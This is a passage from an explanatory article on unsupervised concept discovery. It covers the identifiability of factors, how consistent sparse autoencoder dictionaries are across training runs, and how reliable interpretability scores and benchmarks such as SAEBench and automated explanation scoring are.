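The rotated factors are now correlated and the true ones are not, so a method that requires independence within every age group can reject the rotation. This works only if age affects the two factors differently. If both variances rose to 4, the covariance of the rotated factors would still be 0. The true factors must also be independent within each age group, which is doubtful for knees because arthritis causes both spurs and narrowing.

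Pairs of examples that differ in only a few factors also help. If two X-rays differ only in spur size, *z*₁ changes and *z*₂ does not, but *u*₁ and *u*₂ both change. A method that selects the description with the fewest changes will therefore select the true factors. According to the survey *Disentangled Representation Learning* (2022), such methods can work without labels for which factors a pair shares. But they need pairs in which some factors stay fixed, and they cannot separate factors that always change together. Two X-rays of the same knee taken years apart might not be enough, because spurs and narrowing often progress together.

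Known interventions provide similar evidence. If an experimenter fixes spur size at 0 and lets narrowing vary, *u*₁ always equals −*u*₂, whereas the true description has one constant factor and one that varies freely. The experimenter must change one factor without disturbing the others, and do this for enough factors to tell them all apart. This is easy in a computer simulation but usually impossible in a patient.

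Researchers can also restrict how the factors produce the data. In *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) assume that each factor influences the observation independently of the others. They show that this assumption excludes several false solutions without requiring an additional variable.

Sparse autoencoders rely on the assumption that only a few concepts are present at once. If no X-ray showed both spurs and narrowing, every example would lie on one of the two true axes. The true description would then need only one non-zero value per example, while the rotated description would need two for almost every example.

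For a dictionary with more directions than dimensions, sparsity also has to make each decomposition unique. The absorption example shows how this can fail, since the separate entries for "starts with S" and the rest of the meaning of "short" give the same vector, (3, 4), as the combined entry:

3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) = 5 × (0.6, 0.8)

If two entries may be active at once, both decompositions are allowed. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a condition that prevents this:

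spark(**D**) > 2*m*

Here *m* is the largest number of entries that may be active, and the spark is the size of the smallest set of directions in the dictionary **D** in which one direction is a weighted sum of the others. In the example, the spark is 3, so the condition holds when *m* is 1 but not when *m* is 2. Checking the condition for a large dictionary is generally infeasible.

Uniqueness for a known dictionary does not guarantee that training will find that dictionary. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a theorem under which two dictionaries must match, apart from the order and scale of their entries. It requires exact reconstruction, a condition like the one above and a sufficiently varied set of examples. With *d* entries, *k* of them active at a time, the set in the theorem contains

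*k* × (number of ways to choose *k* entries from *d*)²

examples. For 16 entries with three active, that is 3 × 560² = 940,800. For 4,096 entries with 40 active, it is more than 10¹⁹⁴. Smaller sets may be enough, and Song and colleagues come close to the true dictionary in a synthetic test with only 50,000 examples. But the theorem itself gives no guarantee for a dictionary of realistic size. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves identifiability even when the number of features is unknown and larger than the number of dimensions, provided that each example contains few features and that features are strong enough when present.

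### Whether the theorem reaches sparse autoencoders

The theorem of Locatello and colleagues does not apply directly to sparse autoencoders. It covers any decoder and any independent factors with a density, whereas a sparse autoencoder adds up directions and keeps most activations at exactly zero. These two constraints are the kind of built-in preferences that the theorem shows are needed. They identify the right concepts only if the language model represents concepts as sparse sums of directions.

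*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves a separate impossibility result. For some dictionaries, whenever one encoder reconstructs the activations to a given accuracy, another does so equally well but activates different entries for some inputs. Two training runs could therefore learn the same dictionary but assign different concepts to the same text, as with the two decompositions of (3, 4).

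The researchers also proved that both the dictionary and the activations are nearly identifiable when reconstruction is accurate, directions that occur together in the data are close to perpendicular, and concepts occur in enough different combinations. For example, if two concepts always appear together, the data provide no way to tell them apart.

They then trained autoencoders with 4,096 entries, 40 of them active at a time, on activations from the small language model Pythia-160M. After matching the entries from two runs, they measured overlap as the number of entries active in both runs divided by the number active in either. The overlap averaged 0.40 for a standard design, which corresponds to about 23 shared entries out of 40. Allowing entries to have negative activations raised it to 0.63, because one entry can then represent two opposite directions. A more powerful encoder had the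 lowest reconstruction error but an overlap of only 0.38, so better reconstruction did not make the entries more consistent between runs.

### How far dictionaries from different seeds agree

If the concepts were identifiable and training always found them, it would find the same ones whatever the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed that set the starting weights. They paired the entries of two dictionaries one to one to maximise their average similarity, once comparing encoder weights and once comparing decoder directions. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46 degrees) in each pairing.

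Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, went further and trained 96 autoencoders on the same activations. They counted how often each entry reappeared in the other runs, comparing only decoder directions. Song and colleagues instead measured the average similarity of matched entries. The table gives results for TopK autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of the largest activations:

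| Study | Language model | Dictionary entries | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% of entries shared by two runs |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | about 33,000 | 42% shared by two runs |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | about 16,000 | an entry reappeared in 75% of other runs on average |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | about 16,000 | average similarity of 0.80 |

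The figures differ partly because the studies used different measures and dictionary sizes, and Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agree less. Song and colleagues also chose the settings that gave the most agreement. In their data, similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest entries to 0.96 for the most common. The low similarity for rare entries is a problem for anyone who wants to monitor rare behaviour.

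The studies disagree about which autoencoders are most stable. Song and colleagues found TopK designs among the best, while the other two teams found more agreement between runs when training penalises the sum of the activations. In the experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, 81% of entries in a penalised autoencoder reappeared in at least 95% of other runs, compared with 52% for TopK at similar sparsity. But the penalised autoencoder explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK.

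Different results from different seeds do not prove that the concepts are unidentifiable. In the rotation example, all the descriptions fit equally well, but training can also stop at a solution that is hard to improve yet not necessarily the best, which is how Paulo and Belrose explain their results. Too little data is another cause. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), one design trained on 5 million activation vectors shared only 2% of its entries with a reference trained on 500 million, although it reconstructed activations nearly as well. With 50 million, it shared 29%. In the GPT-2 experiment, more data did not remove all the instability, and about 8% of entries still almost never reappeared after training on 10 billion vectors.

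Gerasimov and colleagues found that these unstable entries had little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions, and often responded to fragments of words. Their individual directions changed from run to run, but together they occupied much the same part of the activation space. This would happen if each run used different axes within the same plane, as in the rotation example, although the researchers do not claim that this explains every unstable entry.

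An entry that appears in only one run may still have a clear meaning. Paulo and Belrose found one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with no close match in the second run. Even across nine runs, about 35% of entries appeared in only one. An auditor who finds no entry for deception in a dictionary therefore has weak evidence that the model does not represent it. Training several dictionaries reduces the risk of missing a concept. Gerasimov and colleagues built a more stable dictionary by pooling entries that recurred across runs, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality.

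### From identified factors to human words

Even if every run found the factors that generated the data, people might not recognise them. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) distinguishes these factors from the concepts in a particular person's vocabulary. Biological processes determine how a ripe apple looks, but most people call it red. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial", which means nothing to many patients.

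They describe naming a network's units as a game of name transfer. The user has knobs that each change one of her concepts in the input, and a display showing the network's units. If turning the "narrowing" knob changes only unit 2, she can call that unit "narrowing". With the rotated factors, the same knob would change both units, so she could not give either a clear name.

The game needs the same two properties as GlanceNets. First, each unit must respond to only one knob, which Marconato and colleagues prove is equivalent to disentanglement. Second, the unit's average value must rise or fall steadily as the user turns that knob. Disentanglement is not enough without this second property. For example, a unit that encodes narrowing of grades 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 2, 0, 3 and 1 carries only one concept, but a user will struggle to understand it because its value falls, rises and falls again as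 the grade increases.

Some concepts need looser rules. Two units may represent an object's position together, and the user can name them as a pair if she can predict how they change. Concepts may also influence one another. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, so the "temperature" knob should also affect the colour unit. The match need not be perfect, since people can communicate without agreeing exactly on what every word means.

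Users rarely have such knobs. Marconato and colleagues note that people usually name units by collecting or constructing inputs annotated with human concepts and looking for units that match. Discovery without labels therefore postpones some of the labelling until after training, though naming may take fewer labels if the factors are already separate. The names may also be wrong for new kinds of input. Marconato and colleagues cite experiments by Montero and others in which representations did not stay disentangled for unfamiliar combinations of factors.

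The game can only transfer names that the user already has, so it cannot name the undescribed patterns in a metamaterial.

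## How discovered concepts are scored and how far the scores can be trusted

A method that discovers concepts without labels is most valuable when it finds something nobody has described, such as the patterns that give a metamaterial its band gap, but such findings are also the hardest to score. Rudin and colleagues note that researchers can check whether a method separates known concepts, even when a dataset lacks some of the labels. For metamaterials, there are no true labels to compare with, and often even materials scientists could not judge the results.

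Existing labels can also make a good method look bad. Suppose people have marked 50 bedroom photographs as containing a lamp but have recorded nothing about the lighting. A network learns a concept for warm light, which is active in 40 photographs, 25 of them with a lamp. Scored against the closest label, "lamp", the concept gets an F1 score of 2 × 25 ÷ (40 + 50) ≈ 0.56. This is a poor score for detecting lamps, but the concept may detect warm light very well. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to score discovered concepts and have begun to test the scores themselves.

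### Scores for known factors

The oldest scores apply to simple artificial images with known factors. One of them, the mutual information gap, measures how much more informative the best unit for a factor is than the second best. *An Identifiable Double VAE For Disentangled Representations* (2020) averages this gap over all factors.

The toy knee networks show what this rewards. In this example, a bone spur *b* and a narrow joint *n* each occur in half the knees, independently of each other.

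| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Gap for *b* | Gap for *n* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* | *n* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *b* + *n* | *b* − *n* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2*b* + *n* | *n* | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2*b* + *n* | always 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, only unit 1 carries information about the spur, so that gap is 1. Both units carry the full bit about the narrowing, so that gap is 0. In the last row, unit 1 mixes both findings and unit 2 carries nothing, yet the score is perfect. The gap measures whether one unit carries more information about each concept than any other unit, but not whether that unit also encodes other concepts. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) lists later versions meant to measure both.

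The opposite mistake is also possible, because pure units can have a gap of 0. Suppose narrowing has four equally common grades, from 0 to 3. One unit records whether the grade is at least 2, and another whether it is odd. Both units are pure, but each carries 1 of the 2 bits, so the gap is 0, the same as for the mixed units in the second row. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020) reports that the gap cannot measure how far a concept is from having a single unit. It is unclear how much this matters. According to van Steenkiste and colleagues, researchers commonly agree that each unit should carry one concept, but not on whether each concept should have only one unit.

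Different scores can rank models differently. *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* (2019) found that two common scores were higher for β-VAE models with a high β, even though these models' representations contained less information than those of a competing method. All these scores require a list of the true factors, which nobody has for a language model.

### Recovering concepts from artificial activations

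Researchers can instead generate artificial activations from known directions and check whether a sparse autoencoder finds those directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation vector a weighted sum of about 20 of them. To make the directions as easy to find as they could, they gave the autoencoders a dictionary of exactly 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active entries at a time.

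The fraction of variance that each autoencoder explained was compared with the share of true directions it recovered. Recovery was measured by finding the dictionary entry with the highest cosine similarity to each true direction. An autoencoder can explain all the variance without recovering any true direction. Suppose the true direction is (1, 0) and the dictionary contains (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the vector (1.2, 0) exactly by adding the two entries, although each has a cosine similarity of only 0.6 with the true direction.

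When all directions were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. At a similarity threshold of 0.8, one of the three found only 3 of the 3,200 directions. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to find them.

The researchers then made some directions much more common than others, as in real models. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. A common direction contributes more to the total error, so getting it right reduces that error more.

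These results show that good reconstruction is weak evidence that a method has found the right concepts, but the recovery rates may be different in real models. The artificial directions were random and active independently. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic correlations would only make the task harder. That is plausible, but a language model's activations also have many more dimensions, which could make the task easier by leaving more room to keep directions apart.

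### Matching human annotations

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, returned to human labels, using the attributes in CUB, a collection of bird photographs, and the object labels in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They learned dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 entries from the activations of two image models.

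The first precaution is to let several entries represent one concept together, because sparse autoencoders often split a concept across entries. Suppose four of ten birds have a striped belly. Entry A is active for two of these four birds and no others. Entry B is active for the other two and for one bird without stripes.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
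| Entry B | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Either A or B | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The algorithm picks the best entry, sets aside the birds that entry covers, and then picks the entry that best covers the rest. It stops when the F1 score no longer rises or, in the main tests, after three entries. A larger dictionary has more chances of an accidental match, so the researchers subtract the score of an untrained dictionary of the same size.

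The second precaution is to change one attribute and see whether the matching entries respond. An image generator edited photographs, for example by giving a bird a striped belly instead of a plain one, or by removing an umbrella from a street scene. After checks, 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes remained. The score is

perturbation score = average change for the added attribute − average change for the removed one

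If the entries for "striped" switch on in 60% of the edited images and off in 10%, the first average is 0.5. If the entries for "plain" switch off in 40% and never switch on, the second average is −0.4. The score is then 0.9 out of a possible 2.

This test can expose matches that depend on context. One entry matched COCO's "sports ball" label, but its four strongest images all showed tennis, and one contained no visible ball. If the entry represents tennis scenes, it should stay active when the ball is edited out. In one type of autoencoder trained on bird images, larger dictionaries matched the labels better but responded much worse to the edits. Klotz and colleagues therefore recommend medium-sized dictionaries.

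Their scores also dropped clearly when they replaced the trained dictionary with an untrained one or with random activations. But an existing score, which measures the similarity of the images that activate an entry, hardly changed. The edits were imperfect, as entries matched to attributes that should have stayed the same switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes.

The labels remain the main limit on how far the scores can be trusted. Three of the four strongest images for "orange upperparts" lacked that label because the orange was on the birds' underparts. For "striped breast", one of the strongest images was mislabelled. A concept without a label cannot be matched, so an entry for warm light would still get no credit. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some unmatched entries represent background features that matter to the model.

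### How a language model scores a description

Automated explanation scores avoid human labels. After a language model has described an entry from texts that activate it, a second one, the scorer, uses the description to predict where the entry is active in other texts. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compare four versions:

| Version | What the scorer judges | What the score measures |
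|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How active the entry is on each token | Correlation with the real activations |
| Detection | Whether a passage activates the entry | How well it separates active from inactive passages |
| Fuzzing | Whether marked tokens fit the description | How well it separates correct from incorrect marks |
| Purity | How well each passage fits the description | Whether the best-fitting passages have the highest activations |

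Suppose an entry for legal obligations has activations of 0, 0, 5 and 0 on the words "the tenant shall pay". If the scorer predicts 0, 1, 4 and 0, the correlation between the predicted and actual activations is 0.97. In a detection test with 50 active and 50 inactive passages, a scorer that correctly classifies 45 of the active passages and 42 of the inactive ones has an accuracy of 87%.

A good description of the texts that activate an entry may still fail to predict which new texts will activate it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests this with newly generated texts that should fit the entry. It shows eight entries with explanation scores above 0.9 that responded to none of their new texts. In three of these cases the test may be at fault, since the relevant words came right at the start of the passage. Conversely, some entries scoring 0.6 or less responded to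 at least 80% of their new texts and looked meaningful to the researchers.

### How the set-up changes the score

An explanation score also depends on choices unrelated to the autoencoder. Van der Ben and colleagues tested about 250 entries from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, varying the collection of texts, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the description and the wording of the description.

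They measured whether differences between entries persist when the set-up changes:

reliability = variance between entries ÷ (variance between entries + variance within entries)

If the variance between entries is 0.03 and the variance of one entry's scores from draw to draw is 0.01, reliability is 0.75. The researchers call anything below 0.5 poor. When they changed only the examples, the reliability of detection was 0.18 for Pythia and 0.07 for Apertus, and the reliability of simulation and purity was close to zero. Rewording the description lowered the reliability of these three scores much less, but fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording changed.

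This instability was not visible in the average scores. On Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four collections of text. But for simulation, detection and purity, the ten best entries in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as often as they would by chance. Someone who picks an entry to steer a model because of its high score may therefore be picking one that scored well by luck.

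Together, these choices explained more of the variation in scores than the type of autoencoder did. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. Some of the variation between text collections may be genuine, because an entry for computer code should behave differently on an encyclopedia. But rankings also changed between two collections of general web text. The study used only one scorer, so it may have missed another source of variation.

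### Scoring well without reading the description

A scorer could also get a high score without using the description at all. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing dictionary entries. The active passages in these tests are 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of them the strongest activation falls exactly on the middle token. The middle token is therefore almost always marked in active passages and almost never in inactive ones.

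Chen tested the rule "answer yes if the middle token has a mark" on 500 random entries. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of correct answers for active and inactive passages, was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions. The website does not store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them. Another rule, which uses only the number of marks and does not depend on their reconstructed positions in inactive passages, reached 0.969.

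Other test sets contain different clues to the answers. In an older OpenAI collection, the five texts that activate each unit most strongly come first. Predicting activity throughout those five gave an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. Chen found this rule after looking at the data, though, and GPT-4 had no access to the order. In delphi, a widely used scoring program, 10 of the 50 test passages for each entry were also among the examples used to write the description.

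These rules show that a high score doesn't require a good description, but they don't show that the language models used the same shortcuts. The models rarely followed the middle mark when it pointed to the wrong answer, although there were only 16 such cases per model. Chen also found no clear evidence that the position of the strongest activation changed which entries ranked highest.

Chen fixed the position problem by cutting passages from ordinary text at random points, so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere. The best rule based on position then had a correlation of only 0.015. A commercial decision model called Jev reached 0.331 with the right descriptions but only 0.013 when Chen shuffled them among the entries, so it must have been using their content.

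### Random baselines

A score can also be tested on networks where there should be little to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of language models with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations. In many settings, especially for larger models, the explanation scores were similar to those for the trained models. The scores fell to about chance when the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

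The similar scores may be accurate. A network with random weights still responds differently to different words, so an autoencoder can find an entry for the word "bank", and a language model can describe it correctly. To see whether entries go beyond single words, Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each entry's activation spreads over different tokens. The entropy is 0 bits if one token accounts for all the activation and 3 bits if eight tokens share it equally. In trained models, entropy grew in later layers, while entries from random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The explanation score doesn't reflect this difference because an accurate description scores well whether or not the model had to learn the concept.

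Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one version, they fixed the dictionary's directions at random values. In another, they fixed the encoder weights that largely determine when each entry is active. In a third, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The closest results, on activations from Gemma 2 2B, were:

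| Test | Fully trained | Partly frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Explanation score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one entry | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact and preserving others (RAVEL) | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third version is less random than it sounds, because its entries can still learn a good deal. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction **r** is almost perpendicular to any particular concept direction **t**. Training can turn an entry from **r** into 0.8**r** + 0.6**t**, which has a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and 0.6 with the concept. The versions with completely fixed parts did worse on some tests. They scored about 0.6 on RAVEL, and only about 30% of the entries with a fixed encoder had explanation scores above 0.7.

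Even so, the comparison weakens the case for these scores. An entry with a similarity of 0.6 would not have counted as recovered in the artificial test, but a dictionary of such entries can score almost as well as a fully trained one here. Completely random directions also did well at detecting concepts from a single entry, scoring 0.70 at one setting, the same as the trained dictionary. With 73,728 entries to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as criticism of the tests, not as proof that sparse autoencoders learn nothing.

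### An audit of the standard benchmark

Researchers often compare new autoencoders on SAEBench, a collection of tests that includes explanation scores, probing and RAVEL. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, asked whether six of its measures give stable results, improve as an autoencoder trains, and agree with the truth on artificial data. Two of them failed:

- **Spurious correlation removal** trains a classifier on biased data, removes the dictionary entries most associated with the unwanted concept, and measures how much of the bias disappears. It builds on SHIFT, the method that removed gender from a classifier of professions.
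- **Targeted probe perturbation** removes the entries that matter most to a probe for one class, and measures how much more this harms that probe than the probes for other classes.

When these tests removed 500 entries, both scores fell as the autoencoders trained, as though training made the autoencoders worse. Chanin also applied the tests to 35 autoencoders trained on artificial activations with 16,384 known directions. With ten entries removed, the first measure ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 removed, its correlation with the dictionary's true quality was −0.64. The second measure's correlation with true quality was about zero with ten entries removed. Chanin advises researchers to stop using both measures.

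The most reliable measure was a version of probing that uses the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues' study instead of the original benchmark's five datasets. Scores on a similar probing test with artificial data correlated with true quality at between 0.48 and 0.87, except on concepts that the dictionaries were too small to cover. But this test did not distinguish well between the better autoencoders. With 16 entries per probe, almost all of them detected single concepts with more than 99% accuracy, although the average similarity between their entries and the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin could not check explanation scores or RAVEL this way, because artificial directions have no meaning in words.

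Small improvements on these measures are often noise. Chanin ran each test five times on the same autoencoder and calculated how far apart two single results must be before the difference is reliable:

smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × *s* ≈ 3.93*s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the five results, √2 accounts for the noise in both scores being compared, and 2.78 is the usual factor for 95% confidence with five measurements.

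| Measure | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 tasks, five entries | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Explanation score | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, changing the target attribute | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 entries | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 entries | 0.351 | 0.086 |

A rise in the explanation score from 0.84 to 0.85 is therefore too small to show that a new design is better. These thresholds also leave out the noise added by training. Chanin trained four slightly different designs from three random seeds each. On several measures, including RAVEL's score for changing the target attribute, the best design was different for each seed. Only seven of the 34 measures and settings clearly distinguished the designs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Reconstruction error was also the steadiest measure during training,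 but Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test shows that it reveals little about the concepts.

### Tests with people

Researchers have checked whether AI scorers and people judge descriptions alike. Jin and colleagues had three people repeat the description and prediction steps for 30 dictionary entries, and these people's predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated the plausibility of descriptions for 40 entries without seeing the automated scores. Their yes-or-no judgements matched the automated ones for 38 and 37 entries respectively. A language model can therefore replace a person in these tests, but if both see the same unrepresentative passages, they will make the same mistakes. The Atlas study, in which people judged names from lists of words, has a similar limit.

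A stricter test is whether a discovered concept teaches people something. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. They compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero rated best in a position with weaker sequences from its search. They then looked for a direction in its activations that scored the best sequence higher and used as few units as possible.

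They then kept only concepts that were teachable and apparently new. To test teachability, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate a concept and checked its moves in other such positions, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. To test novelty, they compared how well directions from AlphaZero's games and from human games could reconstruct each concept, which eliminated 27.1% of those left.

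Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each first solved puzzles illustrating three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
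| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. In one puzzle, AlphaZero provoked a small weakness near the opposing king that later made it worthwhile to give up its queen for a knight and a bishop. The grandmaster had missed this idea, but after the training solved two of four puzzles on the concept, compared with none before.

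Schut and colleagues describe their study as a proof of concept. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time. The study also had no comparison group, so the grandmasters may have learned to look for the kind of surprising move AlphaZero plays, whatever the concept. The researchers did run this comparison for the weaker version of AlphaZero, and training on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less. Doing the same with people would show whether the concepts themselves mattered.

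The experiment nevertheless avoids the problem that Rudin and colleagues describe. AlphaZero's move could serve as the right answer, so the experiment required no labels for the concepts and no written descriptions, which the researchers found hard to give without oversimplifying.

### What a trustworthy test would need

A trustworthy test would compare every result with the best that a simpler explanation can achieve on the same examples. Dictionary results would be compared with those from an untrained language model and a partly frozen dictionary. Description scores would be compared with those the same scorer gives shuffled descriptions and, as Chen recommends, with the score of the best rule that ignores descriptions. Researchers would have to choose these comparisons before seeing the results. They would also have to repeat the test with new examples and new training runs, and report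 how much the scores vary, as Van der Ben and colleagues advise.

The test would then have to include cases outside the data that suggested the concept. If people have a name for the concept, researchers can write or edit inputs so that only that concept changes, then count both expected and unexpected responses. Chanin's artificial data can help researchers choose a score, because a score that ranks a perfect dictionary below a flawed one is unsuitable for any concept.

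Testing a concept that has no name requires an outcome that people can measure without naming it. For example, two groups of engineers could design new metamaterial cells after studying the same number of examples. One group would study examples of a discovered pattern, and the other would study examples chosen at random from the same network's predictions. A physical simulation could then show which of the new cells have a band gap. If the first group's designs had one more often, the pattern would have proved useful, even if the engineers could not agree on what to call it.
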